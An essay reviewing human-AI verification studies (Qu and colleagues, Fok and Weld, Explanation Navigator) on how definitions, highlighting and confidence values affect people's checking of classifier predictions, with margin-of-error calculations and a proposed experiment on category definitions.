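Someone who knows a category's definition but hasn't been shown the relevant facts in the article still has to find them. Someone who has been shown those facts but misunderstands the definition will confidently accept wrong answers, much like the participants who accepted the article about suicide survivors.

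A definition gives a checker the standard to apply but doesn't help them find the evidence. Fok and Weld describe a spectrum from no verification to easy verification, and where a definition falls on it depends on how hard the evidence is to find. A definition may be enough for checking a two-line product description, but for a dense medical abstract, the checker may also need help finding a sentence such as "31 of 212 patients died". If a highlighted sentence doesn't meet the definition, another sentence in the text still might.

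Exclusion criteria make some rejections easy to verify. To rule out a drama about 1944 as a period piece, a checker only needs to know that it came out in 1944. Accepting a film takes more work, because the checker has to confirm that it meets the inclusion criterion and that no exclusion criterion applies. Highlighting only the evidence for the category helps with just the first of these checks. A checker choosing between the categories "mortality" and "Fatal Outcome" needs both definitions so that she can compare them.

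If this is right, definitions and highlighting should help more together than their separate effects would suggest. But a definition will help only if it tells the checker something new. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) makes a similar point about explanations in general. It reanalyses two experiments to measure how much useful information the explanations added to what people already used. In the experiment on deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The explanations added little in the experiment on sentiment, so the lack of much improvement there is unsurprising.

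The result for deceptive text can be consistent with Fok and Weld, who count fake reviews among the failures, because the two papers use different tests. *Explanations are a Means to an End* compares how people do with and without an explanation, while Fok and Weld ask whether people and AI together beat both alone. An explanation can help people without meeting that harder test, as in the deception studies Qu and colleagues cite, where people improved with help but remained less accurate than the classifier.

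### Thirty participants and two hundred

Confidence values and highlighting together significantly improved accuracy in the film study but not in the study of medical topics. The difference may simply be due to the size of the studies, so it doesn't establish that these features help only when people already know the category, as most people do with romance films and few do with hematology.

A rough margin of error for the difference between two interfaces is

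1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct judgements and n is the number of judgements per interface. This simple version treats every judgement as independent.

| | Medical topics | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements per interface | 360 | 2,000 |
| Gain in accuracy with both features | 3.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Margin of error | about 7 points | about 3 points |
| Range of plausible gains | −4 to +10 points | +1.5 to +7.5 points |

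The range for medical topics includes the whole range for films. If the features had really improved accuracy on medical topics by 4.5 points, Qu and colleagues' study of 30 participants would have had only about a 25% chance of finding a significant effect. They would have needed about 155 participants for an 80% chance.

The real margins may be somewhat wider or narrower, because each person made many judgements and different people judged the same items. Even with equal numbers, the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of familiarity, because the two studies also differed in who took part and how long people spent on each item.

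Qu and colleagues write that the features in the film study helped people outperform both unaided users and the system. That would contradict Fok and Weld's theory, because people would have achieved complementary performance without an explanation that let them verify the system's predictions. But the researchers chose the films so that the system was right about exactly half of them, which meant that anyone who did better than chance would beat it. People with the plain interface also beat it, and they weren't really unaided, since they could see the genres the system had predicted.

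### Confidence and time

Both studies found that people can feel better about the task without doing it better. In the film study, for example, adding confidence values to the plain interface made people more confident when they agreed with the system (5.83 out of 7, up from 5.59), but those agreements were correct no more often.

The interviews about medical topics suggest one reason. Eighteen participants used the confidence value to double-check a decision they had already made, and 23 used the highlighting for this. Someone who wrongly accepts an article because it mentions death will feel more certain when the highlighted sentences also mention death, even though the highlighting reflects the same mistake.

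Asking for the person's judgement before showing her the system's might help. The label and highlighting would then not influence her judgement, though she could still misread the category. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent judgements from people and AI instead of having the AI advise the person.

People's impressions of time were also unreliable. Eleven participants in the medical-topic study said highlighting helped them finish faster, but on average people took 15 seconds longer per article when the features were available. Some of those eleven may have worked faster, but others evidently slowed down. Participants reported spending time learning how the features worked, double-checking their decisions, and reading more carefully when the system's confidence was low.

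If the 3.1-point gain on medical topics is real, people judging 1,000 articles would make 31 more correct decisions and spend about four extra hours, or eight minutes for each additional correct decision. The extra time could be worthwhile for a review of drug safety but not for someone browsing PubMed.

### When accepting a wrong prediction is reasonable

Fok and Weld object to counting every time someone accepts a wrong prediction as over-reliance, because this judges people by the outcome. If an AI makes the same prediction for two identical loan applications and only one borrower repays, accepting the prediction would count as over-reliance in one case and good judgement in the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart.

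They prefer to ask whether the person had a good strategy, which is to accept the AI's answer when it is more likely to be right than the person's own. By this standard, whether participants in the medical-topic study relied on the system too much depends on how accurate the system was.

With the plain interface, they rejected about 32% of the right predictions and 52% of the wrong ones. If people with the same tendencies checked 1,000 predictions from a classifier that was right 90% of the time, the results would be:

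| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right predictions | 615 | 285 |
| 100 wrong predictions | 48 | 52 |

Users would decide correctly in 667 cases, compared with 900 if they accepted everything. Their rejections would do more good than harm only if the classifier were right less than about 62% of the time. In the study it was right only half the time, so users were better off using their own judgement.

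People who know that a classifier is right 90% of the time would probably reject fewer of its answers. Qu and colleagues call for research on how knowing a system's accuracy affects how willing people are to agree with it. An interface that displays accuracy should give it for each category, since a classifier can be good at recognising surgery but poor at recognising mortality.

A useful tool has to increase rejections of wrong predictions more than rejections of correct ones. Making people more suspicious isn't enough. Two participants in the medical-topic study said they had rejected correct predictions because the confidence values were close to 60%. Ten described losing trust after mistakes in the highlighting or other features. A label can be correct even when its highlighting is poor, and a person who rejects a correct label for that reason makes a new error.

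### Explaining what an explanation can't show

The *Explanation Navigator* study tested whether people can learn to recognise the limits of an explanation. Its 316 participants looked at an AI's scores for people applying for a higher credit card limit. Some saw a chart of how much each factor, such as the rate of on-time payments, had raised or lowered an applicant's score. Others saw curves showing how the score would change if one factor changed.

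People easily read too much into such displays. A steep curve shows only that changing that factor would change the score a lot. In earlier interviews for the same study, however, one person concluded that on-time payments had affected the current score most because their curve was the steepest.

The researchers compared three conditions. One group saw the explanation with a short note about what it showed. Another could also ask a chatbot questions, and the chatbot pointed out when the explanation couldn't answer them. For the third group, the chatbot then showed a different explanation that could. Everyone later answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation", and people gave it this often:

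| Help available beforehand | Chart of factors | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated the explanation's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also showed a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

It helped when the chatbot stated the limits, but people still missed about half of the unanswerable questions about the chart and almost two-thirds of those about the curves. With the chart, scores on the questions that did have an answer also rose, from 67.6% to 79.2%. Those scores would have fallen if people had simply become more inclined to answer "cannot tell".

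Part of the improvement may have come from extra time and attention. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, and they spent six or seven minutes doing so. The online study had no comparison group that used a chatbot without any discussion of limits.

The better-informed groups didn't find the explanations significantly easier to understand. People who learned the chart's limits without seeing another explanation rated it as less detailed than people who had only the note did. Ratings can therefore stay level or fall while understanding improves, just as they can rise while accuracy stays the same. A designer who asked users which of these displays felt more informative might choose the wrong one.

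This study was about the scope of explanations, not of categories. Someone can know that a curve doesn't rank the factors without knowing what mortality covers. But *Explanation Navigator* draws on research into correcting misconceptions, which found that it helps to identify the wrong idea, explain why it is wrong and provide the right one. That supports trying the same approach with definitions, by adding NLM's warning about confusing death with mortality to the entry that users see, along with the reason the two differ.

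### An experiment on definitions

Neither of Qu and colleagues' studies varied the definition. An experiment could do this by giving one group no definition, another a one-line definition, and a third full criteria that include exclusions and the most easily confused category. Each person would be in only one group, because they would remember any definition they had already read. Everyone would judge half the items with highlighting and half without.

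The experiment should use categories that people misread, since defining "horror" probably wouldn't change many people's answers. *Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests first testing people without explanations to find out what information they lack, and the same approach would identify these categories. The experiment should also include easily confused pairs, which the medical-topic study left out. The group without a definition shouldn't be able to look one up, as some participants in that study did.

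Half the items should be clear cases, such as a Victorian drama, that people would classify correctly with almost any reasonable understanding of the category. The other half should be borderline cases, such as a film set in the 1970s or a wartime drama made during the war, that people can classify correctly using the full criteria but would get wrong if they had a common misunderstanding of the category. People who maintain the category should label these in advance. If they still disagree about an item after applying the criteria, it has no correct answer, and the researchers should use it only to test whether participants notice the difficulty.

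Researchers should report accuracy separately for clear and borderline items, along with how many wrong predictions people accepted, how many correct ones they rejected, and how long they took. If the items concern people, researchers should also compare errors across groups. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, warns that judging human-AI teams by accuracy alone can encourage unfair decisions.

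Different results would support different accounts of how definitions work:

| Account | Expected result |
|---|---|
| People lack a standard for judging membership | Full criteria improve accuracy on borderline items but make little difference on clear ones |
| People only scan definitions for keywords | Full criteria help no more than one line |
| A longer text just makes people cautious | People reject more right predictions as well as more wrong ones |
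| Verification requires both a standard and evidence | Highlighting helps more with full criteria than with no definition |

The experiment should also measure what people learn about the category. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) argues that such learning deserves more attention. If people learn the criteria, they should judge later items from the same category better, which would offset some of the time spent reading.

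The last result in the table would be the hardest to detect, because it requires comparing two differences. Suppose highlighting improves accuracy on borderline items by five points more with full criteria than with no definition. By the same simple calculation as before, an 80% chance of detecting this would require about 3,000 borderline judgements for each of the six combinations, or 900 people each judging 20 borderline and 20 clear items. At the pace of the earlier studies, each person would need about half an hour for film summaries and more than an hour for medical abstracts.
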